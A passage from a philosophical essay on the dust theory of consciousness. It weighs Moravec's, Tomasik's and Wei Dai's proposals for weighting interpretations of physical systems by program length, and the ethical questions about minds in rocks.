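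Observers don't need a completely orderly world, because your brain can work perfectly well while the tiles behave chaotically. This weakens the objection that only orderly worlds contain anyone to notice. A comment in the online discussion *Getting over dust theory* suggests something similar to that objection, that lawful simulations have more observers in them. Egan compares our world only with others whose observers have a lasting sense of their own existence, and he thinks the chaotic ones would still outnumber the uniform ones by billions to one.

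A better reply is that if there are infinitely many arrangements of both kinds, it isn't clear what "outnumber" means. We can pair off the whole numbers exactly with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), even though there seem to be twice as many whole numbers. The argument therefore needs a rule for how much weight to give each arrangement. Weighting them equally is one choice, and a defender of the theory can look for another.

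Moravec suggested that each of us exists in many universes but is most likely to be in one of the simplest. He compared this to the way we come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456, because so many digits have to be right to give the longer number.

### Giving each reading a weight

Brian Tomasik makes this kind of weighting explicit in "How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind", an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. His idea is to use every interpretation of a physical system at once, but to give some of them much more weight than others. Let *c*(*p*, *i*) be the computation that system *p* performs under interpretation *i*, V the moral value of that computation, and *w* the weight of the interpretation. Then:

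Value of *p* = the sum, over all interpretations *i*, of V(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*

The weights for one system add up to 1. Tomasik suggests making *w* proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the interpretation. Suppose a system can be interpreted only as a thermostat, with K = 10 and a value of 0, or as an animal in pain, with K = 13 and a value of −90. The animal interpretation needs three more bits, so it gets an eighth of the thermostat interpretation's weight. The weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the system's value is (8/9 × 0) + (1/9 × −90) = −10.

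Tomasik would also give less weight to an interpretation that works only by luck or would fail if the inputs had been different. Unlike Moravec, he doesn't think there is a deep fact about which things are conscious. For him, the weights express how far we should treat something as a mind and how much we should care about it.

He also considers treating the weights as probabilities, as scientists do when they compare theories by simplicity and fit to the data. But the best theory of everything a brain does is the physics of its particles, so with enough data the physics might get nearly all the weight, leaving hardly any for the mind.

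A more serious difficulty is that Tomasik counts any part of the universe as a physical system. A small rock has about 10^25 atoms, so it contains 2^(10^25) different collections of atoms. Even if an agonised mind had a weight of only 2^−1000 in each collection, the total would be enormous. We can prevent this by also halving the weight for each bit needed to pick out the collection. An arbitrary collection takes about one bit per atom, to specify whether that atom is included, so the lower weights offset the huge number of collections.

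### Paying for the address

In the late 1990s, the computer programmer Wei Dai came up with a rule that penalizes both. Its supporters call it UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Under this rule, the weight of an experience is the chance that a computer given random binary digits as its program prints out a description of that experience. The chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2^−*n*, so every extra bit halves the weight.

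Supporters usually assume that the shortest program has one part that generates a world and another that finds the experience in that world and reads it out. Nobody has proved that the shortest programs divide this way. If they do, the first part is the same for every experience in our universe, so we only need to compare the second.

Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to find and read the experience in your brain, and 6,000 to find and read one in a rock. The rock's mind gets 2^−1000 of your weight, or about 10^−301. If every one of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had hosted a new mind of this kind in every nanosecond since the Big Bang, all those minds together would still have less than 10^−194 of your weight. A mind in a real rock would have far less weight still, because the instructions for reading the rock would have to contain the mind's whole program.

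The rule also means that someone who believes that every arrangement exists can still expect the wall of tiles not to flicker. Say you are about 32 years old, so you have lived for about a billion seconds. A program that generates your orderly life only has to keep following the laws of physics. A program that scrambles the tiles in the next second must also specify that second, which takes about 30 bits, and the colours of the tiles, which takes another 100. Each scrambled wall therefore gets about 2^−130 of the weight of the orderly one. There are 2^100 scrambled walls, so together they get about 2^−30 of that weight, or one part in a billion.

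### The patient in bed 1,000

Although this weighting succeeds there, it can give different weights to people who are exactly alike. In a ward of a thousand patients with identical brains and identical pain, the shortest way to find one might be by bed number. In binary, bed 1 takes one digit and bed 1,000 takes ten, so the first patient would have 512 times the weight of the last, though nothing about the patients themselves justifies the difference. A doctor with a single dose of painkiller would have to give it to the patient in bed 1, and should prefer even slight relief for that patient to great relief for the one in bed 1,000.

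Supporters accept such cases partly because, if a ward held infinitely many identical patients, their weights couldn't all be equal and still add up to 1. Some patients would have to count for less, but this doesn't explain why bed numbers should decide which ones.

They might not decide it, because the shortest program might instead look for the tallest patient or the one nearest the door, and nobody knows how to find out. The answer also depends on the programming language, as it does for any measure of this kind. A change of language that altered the lengths by 1,000 bits could cancel the rock's entire disadvantage. The rule fixes the weight of every mind only after we've chosen a language, and we can't base that choice on any fact about minds.

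If we slice a computer with wires two atoms thick into two computers with wires one atom thick, it's hard to say when one mind becomes two. Some supporters of the rule argue that it avoids this problem, because the thick computer is twice as easy to find as either thin one, so the total weight stays the same throughout. But then a simulated person ought to pay for thicker wires, even though she could never feel the difference. Dai himself has since given up the rule.

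### Should we worry about pain in rocks?

If all these minds counted equally, the minds in a single rock would outweigh all the people and animals on Earth in any count of welfare. The rock would contain every possible agony and every possible joy, and we couldn't change that. Smashing the rock would leave the same minds in the gravel, and curing a disease wouldn't reduce the amount of suffering because the same suffering would continue in the dust. Someone who counted welfare this way would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

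Moravec accepts many of these consequences. He says that people who run detailed simulations of suffering aren't necessarily more wicked than novelists, because the suffering exists anyway and they "merely look on". He thinks cruelty to people in the street is worse only because its effects spread into the future we will have to live in. He admits the disturbing implication that what happens in a sealed enclosure may matter no more than a video game if everyone outside can forget it.

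That is a terrible conclusion, and he could use his own view to avoid it. He thinks we are much more likely to be in simple worlds than in complicated ones, and he uses this to explain why the laws of physics are stable. He doesn't use it to explain why torture is wrong, but he could say that pain in a simple world counts for more, and that a torturer adds to that pain.

Egan takes the opposite attitude. His main regret about the novel is that he treated the idea of evolving intelligent life inside a computer uncritically. He says anyone who really did this would be morally bankrupt, because billions of creatures would suffer and die along the way. On the pure dust theory, those creatures would suffer whether or not anyone ran the program.

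With weights, the complex minds in rocks no longer matter much. Their total weight stays small even though there are many ways to read a rock. If a record of the rock is a million digits long, each million-digit key that could decode it produces a different string, so the proportion of keys that reveal a mind in agony is the same as the proportion of million-digit strings that describe one. That proportion is presumably minute. Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by intuition. He guesses that the weight of his own brain in a wall is about as small as the chance of randomly moving particles forming a brain.

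Simple minds are a bigger problem. Almost anything implements an automaton that goes from one state to another and stops, since we can call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. This interpretation is very short, so it gets a lot of weight. Tomasik says that we could give such a trivial computation almost no moral value, or accept that simple processes dominate ethics because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 10^40 simple processes. If each were worth 10^−30 of a person, together they would matter as much as ten billion people. If each were worth 10^−50, together they would matter a ten-billionth as much as one person. We can't work out which figure to use by weighting interpretations.

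It also isn't clear what a weight of 2^−1000 means for a creature in pain. If it means that the pain is less real, the pain would presumably still feel just as real to the creature. If it means only that we care less, the weight reflects our decision to ignore the creature and doesn't show that the decision is justified.

### A cloud of almost-yous

Lanier objects that an infinite cloud of slightly different consciousnesses around each person severely violates Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need to. He was criticising Chalmers's view, but the objection applies even more strongly to Moravec's.

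Moravec argues in defence that a large collection can be simpler than one of its members. A few words are enough to specify the library of all possible books, but specifying most of the individual books in it takes a whole book. Moravec (1999), in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, says that the totality of universes likewise takes no information to construct. This is a fair reply if Occam's razor concerns the length of a theory and not the number of things in it.

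But a theory also has to predict what we are likely to see. The library contains everything you could have seen this morning, so it can't by itself explain why you saw a wall and not a blizzard of tiles. To get a prediction, we have to add an assumption about where in the library you are likely to be. Dai's rule does this, but then the theory is no longer free of assumptions, because it includes the rule and a choice of language.

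The rule does at least limit the total weight of Lanier's cloud. Naming one of your brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. If the instruction to leave it out takes another ten, each version of your brain missing one neuron has about 2^−46 of your brain's weight, and all 86 billion versions together have about a thousandth of it. Their experiences would be nearly the same as yours, so including them would hardly change a count of welfare. Lanier could answer that all these versions still exist, since the rule limits only how much they count.
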